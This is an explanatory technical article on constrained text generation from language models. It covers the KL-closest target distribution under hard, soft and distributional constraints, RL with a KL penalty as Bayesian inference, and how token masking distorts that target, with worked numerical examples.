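# Constrained text generation as sampling from the distribution closest to a language model

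## Language models, constraints and distances between distributions

Constrained text generation means getting a language model to produce text that meets a stated requirement, such as following a format that another program can read or containing no abuse. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, which it learns from a large body of writing. Imposing a requirement means reducing the probability of texts that break it to zero and redistributing that probability among the remaining texts in some way.

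One proposal is to satisfy the requirement while changing the original model, called the base model a, as little as possible. Among all the probability distributions that satisfy the requirement, the target distribution g is the one closest to a under a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence). Constrained generation then consists of specifying g and finding a way to sample texts from it.

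### From single tokens to whole texts

The standard kind of language model is autoregressive. It generates a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step a neural network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training such networks, gives the usual formula for a whole text x with tokens x₁ to x_T, which multiplies the steps together:

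a(x) = a(x₁) · a(x₂ | x₁) · a(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · a(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a text begins with "It" with probability 0.2, "rained" follows "It" with probability 0.05, and an end-of-text token follows "It rained" with probability 0.3. The text "It rained" then has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.003. If there is a prompt, every factor also depends on it.

Left to right is only one of the possible ways to factor a distribution over texts, as *Thinking into the Future* stresses, but it is very convenient. Each factor comes from a list of probabilities that sums to one, so the whole distribution also sums to one, as Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. If we set a maximum length and add up the probabilities of all texts that differ only in their last token, the last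 factors sum to one and drop out. The same happens with the token before, and so on back to the start, so we know the total is one without listing all the texts.

The same factors also let us draw texts. We draw the first token from a(x₁), then each next token given the tokens before it, until we draw the end marker. This procedure outputs "It rained" with probability exactly 0.003. An autoregressive model is therefore both a distribution, which gives the probability of any text, and a sampler, which produces texts with those probabilities.

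A sampler's output distribution, s, can differ from the model's distribution even when the model is an ordinary one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes choosing each token either by drawing it at random from the model's probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. Under the second rule, the same prompt always gives the same text, so s puts probability 1 on a text to which the model itself may give a tiny probability. Other samplers are easy to run, but their output probabilities are hard to compute. A program that draws ten texts and returns the longest takes only a few lines of code, but computing the probability of a particular output requires knowing how often the model produces something longer.

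### Hard, soft and distributional constraints

A hard constraint is a yes-or-no test on whole texts that every output must pass. A common example is requiring valid JSON, a format in which programs exchange data, with strict rules about brackets, commas and quotation marks. Let b(x) = 1 if a JSON parser accepts the text x, and b(x) = 0 if it does not. The test applies to the finished text, so an opening bracket alone fails, even though valid JSON can start with one.

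Hard constraints can be much simpler than that and still rarely be met. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used constraints such as whether a text contains a certain word. Their base model, OpenAI's early large language model GPT-2, produced "Paris" in about 5 in 10,000 texts and "amusing" in about 6 in 100,000.

A soft constraint is a score that raises or lowers a text's probability without excluding the text. For example, to favor a positive tone, one can have a classifier score each text from 0 (gloomy) to 1 (cheerful), multiply the text's probability by e raised to that score, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. If a text scoring 1 and a text scoring 0 are equally probable under the base model, the cheerful text becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the gloomy one. The same property can instead be a hard constraint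 if one sets a threshold and rejects every text that scores below it.

A distributional constraint specifies the average of some feature over all outputs. Khalifa and colleagues found that only around 7% of the biographies generated by a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies were about women, and they set a target of 50%. No single biography can satisfy or violate that target, so testing texts individually cannot enforce it. In a plain-language account of the same work, Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) observe that controlling each text separately can only impose a property on every output, which would replace one bias with another.

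Averages can also express a hard constraint. Let a feature φ(x) equal 1 if the text x is about sport and 0 otherwise. Its average over all outputs is 1 only if every output is about sport. Khalifa and colleagues use this to state both kinds of requirement in one notation, so a user can ask for all texts to be about sport and half of them to mention a female character.

### Two measures of distance

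More than one distribution usually satisfies a given hard or distributional constraint. For example, a program that prints the same valid JSON file on every run satisfies the constraint that output be valid JSON, but so do many more sensible distributions. Choosing the one closest to the base model requires a way to quantify how far apart two distributions are.

For two distributions p and a over the same texts, the KL divergence is

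KL(p‖a) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / a(x)]

This is the average of log(p(x)/a(x)) over texts drawn from p. Texts with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The biographies make a small worked case, if one lumps all texts into two outcomes. Let a give 0.07 to women and 0.93 to men, and let p give 0.5 to each. Then

KL(p‖a) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.07) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.93) ≈ 0.983 − 0.310 = 0.673 nats

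Since e^0.673 is about 1.96, a draw from p is, in the geometric mean, about twice as probable under p as under a. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(a‖p) = 0.07 · log(0.07/0.5) + 0.93 · log(0.93/0.5) ≈ −0.138 + 0.577 = 0.440 nats

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of |p(x) − a(x)| over all x, which in the example is ½ (0.43 + 0.43) = 0.43. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no text in common, and swapping the two distributions does not change it.

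| Share of women under a → under p | KL(p‖a) | KL(a‖p) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% → 50% | 0.673 | 0.440 | 0.43 |
| 7% → 100% | 2.66 | infinite | 0.93 |

In the second row, the request becomes a hard constraint that allows only biographies of women. KL(a‖p) now contains the term 0.93 · log(0.93/0), which is infinite. KL divergence is infinite whenever its first argument gives some probability to a text that its second argument rules out.

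Under a hard constraint, every permitted distribution p gives zero probability to the failing texts, while the base model a gives them some. KL(a‖p) is then infinite for every candidate p and can't be used to rank them. The divergence to minimise is therefore KL(p‖a), which avoids this problem because softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the base model gives every text at least a little probability.

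*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) notes that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, but emphasises that it is not a metric, meaning a distance that obeys the usual mathematical rules. The paper also uses an inequality that bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence. With total variation defined to include a factor of one half, which Csiszar omits, the bound is the square root of KL/2. For the first row of the table, this bound is 0.58 with KL divergence taken in one direction and 0.47 in the other, while the actual total variation is 0.43.

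A small KL divergence thus guarantees a small total variation distance, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a sampler s matches its target g exactly, except that one output in a thousand is invalid JSON. The total variation distance is 0.001 and KL(g‖s) is about 0.001 nats, but KL(s‖g) is infinite. Reports of a sampler's divergence need to state the direction, because KL(s‖g) penalizes outputs that the target forbids, while KL(g‖s) penalizes the omission of texts that the target allows.

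### Scores without probabilities

The target distribution usually does not arrive as a list of next-token probabilities. It arrives as an energy-based model: a rule that gives every text a non-negative score P(x), where the probability of a text is its score divided by the sum of all scores,

g(x) = P(x) / Z, with Z = Σₓ P(x)

Z is the normalising constant. The term "energy" comes from physics, where the score is written as e^(−E(x)) and E is the energy, so low energy means high probability. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe Z as often unknown and intractable to compute. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, contrasts energy-based models with autoregressive models, which are "self-normalized".

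For a hard constraint, the score of a text x is the base model's probability a(x) if the text satisfies the constraint and zero otherwise. Z is then the probability that a text sampled from the base model satisfies the constraint. Computing the score of a given text takes one pass of the model over it and one check of the constraint.

The scores of two valid texts give the ratio of their probabilities under the target, because Z cancels. If one text scores 0.02 and another 0.01, the first is twice as probable. Computing the probabilities themselves requires Z, which is the sum of the scores of all valid texts. If these two are the only texts with a positive score, Z is 0.03 and the first has probability 2/3. If a third valid text scores 0.03, Z is 0.06 and the first has probability 1/3, although its score and the 2 to 1 ratio are unchanged. Ruling out further texts would require checking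 every possible sequence, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 sequences of only twenty tokens.

Knowing Z would let us compute the exact probability of any given text, but it would not give us a way to draw texts with those probabilities, as Khalifa and colleagues point out. Sampling token by token requires the target distribution's own next-token probabilities. After the prefix "It", the target's probability for "rained" is the total score of all texts that begin "It rained" divided by the total score of all texts that begin "It". Each total is an intractable sum like Z, and every new prefix requires another. An autoregressive model outputs these conditional probabilities directly, whereas an energy-based model defines them only implicitly, through its scores.

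Dai and Du remark that an energy function allows sampling even without the normalising constant. They have in mind Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which start from some text and repeatedly propose a change, accepting or rejecting it by a rule that needs only the ratio of two scores. Such a chain would produce texts with the right probabilities if it ran for ever, but after a finite time the probabilities are generally only approximate. Khalifa and colleagues warn that convergence can be very hard to assess and the sampling extremely slow. A toy model with a few hundred possible texts avoids these problems, because one can list all the texts, add up their scores and draw from the list.

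### From maximum entropy to language models

The idea of choosing a distribution by its closeness to another is much older than language models. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951 for the statistical problem of discrimination, which is telling two populations apart from data.

In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle. Of all the distributions that agree with what one knows, typically a few averages, it selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σₓ p(x) log p(x), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This is also the distribution closest in KL divergence to the uniform distribution u, because KL(p‖u) equals log n minus the entropy of p when there are n possible outcomes. For text, the uniform distribution is a poor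 starting point. The maximum entropy distribution over valid JSON makes every valid file up to the length limit equally likely, and nearly all of those files contain gibberish.

Csiszar's 1975 paper allowed any starting distribution and treated the problem as geometry, with KL divergence playing the role of squared Euclidean distance. The projection of the starting distribution onto a set of distributions is the member of the set closest to it. Csiszar showed that a convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) has at most one projection. If two different distributions tied for closest, an even mixture of them would also be in the set and would be closer. Requirements on averages always define convex sets, because if two distributions have the required average, any mixture of them does too.

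Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman applied this to pretrained language models. By their account, earlier attempts to control such models by training them to maximise a reward often led to "degeneration", in which the average reward rose while coherence and fluency fell. Researchers blamed excessive departure from the original model, and some, including Jaques and colleagues (2017) and Ziegler and colleagues (2019), added a KL penalty to the training objective. The designer sets the rate at which such a penalty trades reward against divergence. Khalifa and colleagues instead fixed the requirement and minimised the divergence from GPT-2 subject to it, which defines a definite target independent of any training method. They then trained a second autoregressive model, which can be sampled from, to approximate this energy-based target. They located the real computational difficulty in this step.

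## Deriving the closest distribution that satisfies a constraint

Under a hard constraint, the distribution closest to the base model is the base model with the texts that violate it removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up by the same factor. Requirements on averages and rewards lead to a similar formula, with an exponential weight in place of the yes-or-no test.

### Hard constraints

A distribution p satisfies a hard constraint b if every text with p(x) > 0 has b(x) = 1. Among all such distributions, the one that minimises KL(p‖a) is

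g(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, with Z = Σₓ a(x) b(x)

Z is the base model's probability of satisfying b, so g is the base model conditioned on b. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call it the gold model. The proof, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes out in full, depends on one substitution:

1. Take any p that satisfies b. Texts with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing to KL(p‖a), so the sum runs over valid texts only.
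2. For a valid text, b(x) = 1 and g(x) = a(x)/Z, so a(x) = Z · g(x).
3. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives KL(p‖a) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / (Z g(x))] = KL(p‖g) − log Z.
4. The term −log Z is the same for every p, while KL(p‖g) is zero when p = g and positive otherwise. Therefore g is the only minimiser, and the minimum is −log Z.

The identity in step 3 holds for every p that satisfies the constraint. Setting p = g shows that KL(g‖a) = −log Z, so the identity can also be written as

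KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) + KL(g‖a)

This is called the Pythagorean identity because it has the same form as the theorem about right-angled triangles, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths and the right angle at g. If a sampler's outputs always pass b, its divergence from the base model is the sum of −log Z, which the constraint makes unavoidable, and KL(s‖g), which is the sampler's error.

The minimum divergence from the base model depends only on how often that model already satisfies the constraint. Kim and colleagues studied 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with the constraint that each text contain the string "amazing". Gemma-2B satisfied this constraint with probability of about 0.0023. The closest distribution that always includes the string is therefore −log 0.0023 ≈ 6.07 nats from Gemma-2B, and it makes every text with the string about 435 times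 as probable as under Gemma-2B. A constraint on grammar or politeness that Gemma-2B satisfied equally often would have the same minimum divergence.

We ruled out the other direction, KL(a‖p), in the previous section because it is infinite for every p that satisfies b. The infinite terms come from texts that fail b. If we drop them and minimise the sum over valid texts alone, we get g again, because that sum equals Z · KL(g‖p) plus a constant.

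### A small example

These quantities are easy to compute for a small base model, which later sections use again. Its first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The text then ends validly with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Exactly one valid text starts with each token.

The valid text that starts with A has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the one that starts with B has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So Z = 0.099, and dividing by Z gives

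g(A) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 0.091 and g(B) = 0.09 / 0.099 ≈ 0.909

The base model starts with A nine times out of ten, but the target g starts with B ten times out of eleven because the base model produces the valid B text ten times as often as the valid A text, and g keeps that ratio. The divergence from the base model is KL(g‖a) = −log 0.099 ≈ 2.31 nats.

In this example, distributions that always satisfy the constraint can differ only in how they divide probability between the two valid texts. The table compares five such divisions.

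| Distribution over the two valid texts | Share of A | KL(p‖a) | KL(p‖g) | Total variation from a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target g | 0.091 | 2.31 | 0 | 0.901 |
| Always B | 0 | 2.41 | 0.10 | 0.910 |
| Half A, half B | 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.55 | 0.901 |
| Base model's odds for the first token | 0.9 | 4.16 | 1.84 | 0.901 |
| Always A | 1 | 4.71 | 2.40 | 0.991 |

In every row, KL(p‖a) exceeds KL(p‖g) by the same 2.31 nats. The fourth row, which is the distribution token masking produces here, is 1.84 nats from the target, even though it looks the most faithful to the base model because it keeps the base model's first-token probabilities. It is this far from the target because it outputs the valid A text 90% of the time, while the base model rarely generates that text.

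Minimising total variation distance, shown in the last column, would not single out one distribution. Any distribution that always passes must move at least 1 − Z = 0.901 of the base model's probability, and many move exactly that much. Three of the five rows tie at this minimum, including one that starts with A 9% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time.

### Requirements on averages

Suppose a distributional constraint sets the averages of k features, φ₁, …, φ_k, and let C be the set of distributions with the required averages. Khalifa and colleagues take the solution from a 2004 tutorial by Csiszár and Shields. Their theorem assumes a finite set of texts, a base model that gives every text some probability, and at least one distribution in C. The closest member of C is then unique and has the form

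g(x) = a(x) · 1[x ∈ S] · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λ_kφ_k(x)) / Z

Here S, the support set, contains every text to which at least one distribution in C gives positive probability. The factor 1[x ∈ S] is 1 for those texts and 0 for all others. Each feature has one weight, written λ₁ to λ_k, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. By the theorem, the Pythagorean identity, KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) + KL(g‖a), also holds for every p in C.

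The exponential form comes from the same kind of cancellation as before. Suppose there is a single feature φ with required average μ, and some λ gives the distribution g(x) = a(x) exp(λφ(x)) / Z exactly that average. Taking logarithms gives log a(x) = log g(x) − λφ(x) + log Z. Substituting this into KL(p‖a) gives

KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) + λμ − log Z

The middle term is the average of λφ(x) under p, which is λμ for every p in C. The last two terms are therefore constant across C, so p = g gives the minimum.

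When all the requirements are hard constraints, S contains exactly the texts that satisfy them all. Every feature equals 1 on those texts, so the exponential is constant over S and cancels when the distribution is normalized, which leaves a(x)b(x)/Z. In a mixed case, where all texts must be about sport and half must mention a female character, S contains the texts about sport, and one weight λ adjusts the share of them that mention a female character.

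Constraints on averages can also exclude texts in less obvious ways. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues asked for 40% of biographies to be about science, 40% about art, 10% about business and 10% about sports. The base model produced roughly 1.5%, 10%, 11% and 19.5%. The targets add up to 100%, so if no biography counts under two headings, they leave no room for other subjects, such as politicians or clergy. The four averages then amount to a hard constraint that excludes more than half of what the base model writes, and the closest distribution that meets them has a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats from the base model.

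Finding S can be difficult, but by the same theorem, distributions of the form a(x) exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z, with finite weights and no support set, can come arbitrarily close to g. A large negative weight on a feature gives texts with that feature almost no probability. Khalifa and colleagues use this approximation whenever at least one of the constraints is distributional.

They also show that requirements can be added one at a time. Projecting a onto the first set of requirements and then projecting the result onto the full set gives the same distribution as projecting a directly onto the full set. The second step must still enforce the earlier requirements, because adding a new one can violate them. For instance, raising the share of scientists will lower the share of women if most of the scientists the model writes about are men.

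### Fitting the weights

The theorem doesn't supply the values of λ. Khalifa and colleagues estimate them by importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to compute averages under another. They draw a batch of texts x₁, …, x_N from the base model and give each an importance weight wⱼ(λ) = exp(λ · φ(xⱼ)), the ratio of its target score to its base-model probability. The estimated averages under the target are then

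μ̂(λ) = Σⱼ wⱼ(λ) φ(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(λ)

Gradient descent adjusts λ until μ̂(λ) is close to the required averages. Every step uses the same batch of texts, since changing λ changes only their weights.

For the biographies, we can find λ by hand. The base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, so a typical batch of 1,000 has 74 biographies of women, each with weight e^λ, and 926 others, each with weight 1. The weighted share of women is 74e^λ / (74e^λ + 926). It reaches one half when e^λ = 926/74 ≈ 12.5, so λ ≈ 2.53.

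After normalisation, every biography of a woman becomes about 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography about 0.54 times as probable. Within each group, probabilities keep their ratios. If biographies of women novelists are twice as common as those of women chemists under the base model, they are also twice as common under the target. The divergence KL(g‖a) is about 0.65 nats, by the same calculation that gave 0.673 nats from a rounded 7% in the previous section. Treating all biographies as just two outcomes gives the exact divergence here because g(x)/a(x) is constant within each group. Other distributions that reach 50% have a larger divergence from the base model. For example, if half of the outputs were one particular biography of a woman with a base-model probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the other half followed the base model's distribution over biographies that are not of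 women, the divergence would be about 34 nats.

The fit has two sources of error, the stopping tolerance and rare features. Khalifa and colleagues stop the gradient descent once the squared distance between the estimated and required averages falls below 0.01. With a single feature, that allows a gap of almost 0.1, so they would accept a λ of about 2.13, which gives 40% women, when the target is 50%. The word "amusing" is so rare in GPT-2's output that a batch of 10,000 texts often doesn't contain it, and the estimated average then stays at zero whatever the value of λ.

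*Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Tomasi, Moor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to discrete diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and fill in tokens in any order. It minimises KL divergence from the model subject to a lower bound on an average.

### Rewards with a KL penalty

A soft constraint gives each text a score r(x), which reinforcement learning calls a reward. One way to take the reward into account without abandoning the base model is to maximise

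J(p) = Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β · KL(p‖a)

where β > 0 sets the price of moving away from a. The solution is

g_β(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z_β

where Z_β is the normalising constant. To check this, substitute log a(x) = log g_β(x) − r(x)/β + log Z_β into the objective. The reward terms cancel and leave J(p) = β [log Z_β − KL(p‖g_β)]. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from g_β. In the previous section's example of a cheerfulness score between 0 and 1, multiplying by e raised to the score corresponds to β = 1. With β = 0.5, the cheerful text would gain a factor of about 7.4 over the gloomy one instead of 2.7.

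Developers have trained many chat models on this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model first learns to predict which of two texts people prefer. The language model then generates texts, the reward model scores them, and training updates the language model's parameters to increase the score minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty changes the nature of the problem. Without it, the best possible model outputs only the text with the highest score, or only the texts that tie for it. This collapse would happen even with a perfect reward function, though we want the model to give other answers besides the best one.

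With the penalty, the optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence under each possibility. Here the prior is a(x) and the likelihood is exp(r(x)/β). In their derivation, Korbak and colleagues set β = 1, let r(x) be zero or negative, and interpret exp(r(x)) as the probability that x meets some standard. For example, if r(x) is the log of the probability that x is inoffensive, then g_β is the base model conditioned on the output being inoffensive. A hard constraint is the case where the likelihood is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for texts that fail.

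Training the language model then amounts to variational inference, which searches a family of tractable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the equivalence was already known in "control as inference", a line of research that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that defining the target should be kept separate from approximating it. For example, the target for a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before is a(x)b(x)/Z (although their text accidentally defines b as 1 for texts that contain a curse, instead of texts that don't). If the system behaves badly, either the target or the approximation was wrong, and the two faults need different fixes. They also argue that the KL term, more than the reward maximisation, explains why such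 training works. Maximising reward without the KL term makes the model degenerate, whereas the method of Khalifa and colleagues gets comparable results by minimising a divergence, in a way that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

Korbak and colleagues' argument describes the optimum, and later replies mostly concern how closely actual training approaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty produces a higher reward model score than early stopping, but no higher true reward, which the score stands for. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during training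 in one set of experiments, and that it offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

A commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* took the equivalence as a reason to use the penalty. The commenter thought that staying close to a language model is principled if the model predicts the world well, because the feedback then only extracts a particular conditioned distribution from it. This argument depends on how well the model predicts the world.

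### The hard constraint as a limit

When the reward is 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest, g_β multiplies the probability of every valid text by e^(1/β) before normalising. This is the same calculation as for the biographies, with 1/β in place of λ. In closed form, Dymetman relates β to the satisfaction rate μ, the share of outputs from g_β that pass:

1/β = log [μ/(1 − μ)] + log [(1 − Z)/Z]

Applied to Gemma-2B and the string "amazing", with Z = 0.0023, the formula gives these values:

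| Satisfaction rate | 1/β | KL(g_β‖a) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% (base model) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.07 | 2.35 |
| 90% | 8.27 | 5.14 |
| 99% | 10.67 | 5.96 |
| 99.9% | 12.98 | 6.06 |
| 100% | infinite | 6.07 |

The distribution does not fully satisfy the constraint at any finite value of 1/β. As 1/β grows, however, its KL divergence from the language model levels off at −log Z, so going from 99% to 100% satisfaction adds only 0.12 nats. This figure does not measure how hard it is to reach the distribution by training or sampling.

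The table also shows that β alone does not indicate how often texts will satisfy the constraint. At 1/β = 1, the string would still appear in only about 0.6% of texts. Dymetman calculates that a satisfaction rate of 90% requires 1/β of about 4.4 if the base model passes 10% of the time, 2.2 if it passes half the time, and 0 if it already passes 90% of the time. He therefore recommends specifying the satisfaction rate and deriving β from it, which requires an estimate of Z.

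As β approaches zero, g_β converges to the hard-constraint target g. The total variation distance between them is 1 − μ, and KL(g‖g_β) is −log μ, so both are about 0.01 when the satisfaction rate μ is 99%. KL(g_β‖g) is infinite for every β above zero, because g_β gives some probability to failing texts. At β = 0 the penalty has no weight and the objective no longer singles out g, since every distribution that always passes scores 1, including one that repeats a single valid text.

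A small weight can also be a problem if the model can't reach the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with five texts, three of which are valid and together have a base-model probability of 0.5. One candidate distribution produces a valid text 93% of the time, and its total variation distance from g is 0.07. Another produces a valid text 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single text, and its distance from g is 0.54. With his numbers, the second candidate scores better on the objective once 1/β exceeds about 16. Dymetman argues that training with a small β therefore tends to concentrate probability on a few valid texts, since a language model can easily learn to repeat a text but often can't represent g. His argument is qualitative and doesn't prove that collapse must occur.

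### Prompts

The derivations so far concern a model that writes texts from nothing. In most applications, a user supplies a prompt x and the model generates an answer y with probability a(y | x). The constraint may then depend on both, and the probability of satisfying it becomes a function of the prompt, Z(x). Conditioning prompt by prompt gives

g(y | x) = a(y | x) b(x, y) / Z(x)

The alternative is to condition prompts and answers jointly. If prompt x has probability ρ(x), the base distribution over pairs is ρ(x) a(y | x), and conditioning it on b gives a distribution proportional to ρ(x) a(y | x) b(x, y). For a given prompt, the answers have the same distribution as when each prompt is conditioned separately. But the probability of each prompt becomes proportional to ρ(x) Z(x), so prompts that the model rarely answers validly become rarer.

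Suppose the first token in the A/B example is the prompt, and users type A in 90% of requests and B in 10%. Conditioning on each prompt separately keeps those shares and makes every answer valid, with a KL divergence of 4.16 nats from the base distribution over prompt-answer pairs. Joint conditioning reduces the divergence to 2.31 nats but lowers the share of A to 9.1%. It gets closer only because it can also change what users ask. A deployed system has to answer the prompts it receives, so it needs to condition on each prompt separately.

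Developers can condition jointly by accident when they build training data. Suppose they take 1,000 prompts from these users, generate one answer to each, and keep the pairs that pass. They will have about 9 pairs with prompt A and 90 with prompt B. The training set will then contain few examples of the prompts the model handles worst. *Logics-STEM* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as reweighting the answers to each prompt. Its method chooses the distribution of prompts separately, based on the problems the model got wrong.

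Kim and colleagues include a task with prompts of this kind. A version of GPT-2 is given the first two sentences of a gloomy story and must continue it, ending on a sentence that a sentiment classifier scores above 0.98 for positivity. The base model succeeded about once in 200 attempts on average, but the pass rate can vary widely between openings. When we condition prompt by prompt, the average KL divergence from the base model is the average of −log Z(x), which is at least −log of the average pass rate.

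For distributional constraints, the choice also changes what the requirement means. Requiring that half of all biographies be about women makes sense across many prompts. If the requirement applied to each prompt separately, half of the answers to "Write a biography of Marie Curie" would have to be about someone who is not a woman.

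## Why full constraint satisfaction does not show an accurate sampler

If every output of a sampler passes the constraint b, the sampler's output distribution s gives no probability to failing texts. The target g also gives them none, but it keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid texts the same as under the base model. The satisfaction rate doesn't measure those ratios, so a sampler can reach 100% and still be very far from g.

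The extreme case is a program that prints the same valid sentence, x₀, on every run. Its satisfaction rate is 100%, but its KL(s‖g) is −log g(x₀). If x₀ is a 30-token text containing "amazing", as in the Gemma-2B example, and Gemma-2B assigns it probability 10⁻³⁰, then dividing by Z = 0.0023 gives g(x₀) ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁸. The KL divergence is therefore about 63 nats, and the total variation distance from g is almost exactly 1.

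Few real samplers are as inaccurate as the one-sentence program, but the most common way of reaching 100% constraint satisfaction also distorts the target distribution, though less severely.

### Token masking

Most software for structured output uses token masking. At each step, a checker finds the tokens that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes. The software sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For JSON, the checker is a parser that reads the text as the model generates it. After an opening brace, for example, it allows only a quotation mark, a closing brace or white space.

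*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes several current engines that work this way, including XGrammar, llguidance and Formatron. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that companies widely use constrained decoding in production, for example in OpenAI's API.

Let y be the text so far and v a candidate next token. Token masking draws v with probability

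s(v | y) = a(v | y) · 1[v is allowed after y] / M(y)

where M(y) is the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every text that masking finishes is valid. Each step leaves a prefix that some continuation can complete, and the mask allows the end marker only when the text so far is already valid.

The proof covers only texts that end. A masked model can keep opening new braces until it reaches its token limit, which leaves invalid JSON even though the mask allowed every step. Dang and colleagues prevent this with a stricter mask that also removes tokens from which no valid ending fits within the remaining budget. This raises the satisfaction rate to 100%, but the mask still only allows or forbids each token. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the guarantee as concerning "what the decoder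 can emit, not what the model prefers".

### Future validity and the exact rule

To sample from g one token at a time, we need to know how likely each token is to lead to a valid text. The future validity h(y) of a prefix y is the probability that the base model's continuation of y results in a complete text that satisfies b. Before the first token, h equals Z, and for a finished text it is 1 if the text satisfies b and 0 otherwise.

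The correct next-token rule follows in two steps:

1. Let a(y) be the base model's probability of starting a text with y. It starts with y and goes on to finish validly with probability a(y)h(y). Under the target, the probability of starting with y is therefore g(y) = a(y)h(y)/Z.
2. The target's probability for the next token v is g(yv)/g(y), where yv is the prefix extended by v. Since a(yv)/a(y) = a(v | y), this gives

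g(v | y) = a(v | y) · h(yv) / h(y)

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) derived this rule for grammar constraints and called h "expected future grammaticality". They point out that token masking amounts to replacing h(yv) with 1 whenever it is above zero. Masking therefore treats a token from which the model would finish validly once in a billion attempts the same as one from which it always would. *GrammarRL* (2026) likewise notes that an allowed token only indicates that some valid completion exists.

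In the A/B example, future validity is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The exact rule gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 ≈ 0.09. Masking keeps the base model's 0.9 for A, because valid texts can start with either token. After A, masking removes the continuations that lead to failure, which hold 99% of the probability, and always outputs the valid ending. It therefore returns the valid A text 90% of the time, compared with 9% under the target distribution.

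The same distortion appears in a formula for whole texts. Multiplying the masked probabilities along a valid text x gives

s(x) = a(x) / [M(y₀) · M(y₁) · … · M(y_T)]

where y₀, y₁, …, y_T are the prefixes that x passes through. The target divides the probability of every valid text by the same number, Z. Masking divides it by the product of the shares that survived each mask, which differs from text to text, and the texts that needed the most correction gain the most. The A text has probability 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, and the B text has 0.09/0.9 = 0.1.

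Every masked output in this example is valid, but the total variation distance from the target is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 and KL(s‖g) is 1.84 nats. KL(s‖a) is the average negative log of the surviving share, 0.9 × 4.605 + 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 4.16 nats. By the Pythagorean identity, it equals 1.84 + 2.31, up to rounding.

### When masking is exact

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct next-token distribution after a prefix if and only if future validity is the same for all allowed tokens. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*. It follows because, over the allowed tokens, the masked probabilities are proportional to a(v | y) and the correct ones to a(v | y)h(yv). Both sets sum to one, so they agree only if h(yv) is constant. For s to equal g over whole texts, the condition must hold at every prefix that can still lead to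 a valid text.

A required opening meets the condition. If every text must begin with "Dear Sir", the mask allows only one token at each step of the opening, so there are no alternatives to compare. After that, every continuation is valid, so h is 1. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) gives such fixed prefixes as an easy case in which exact sampling is immediate.

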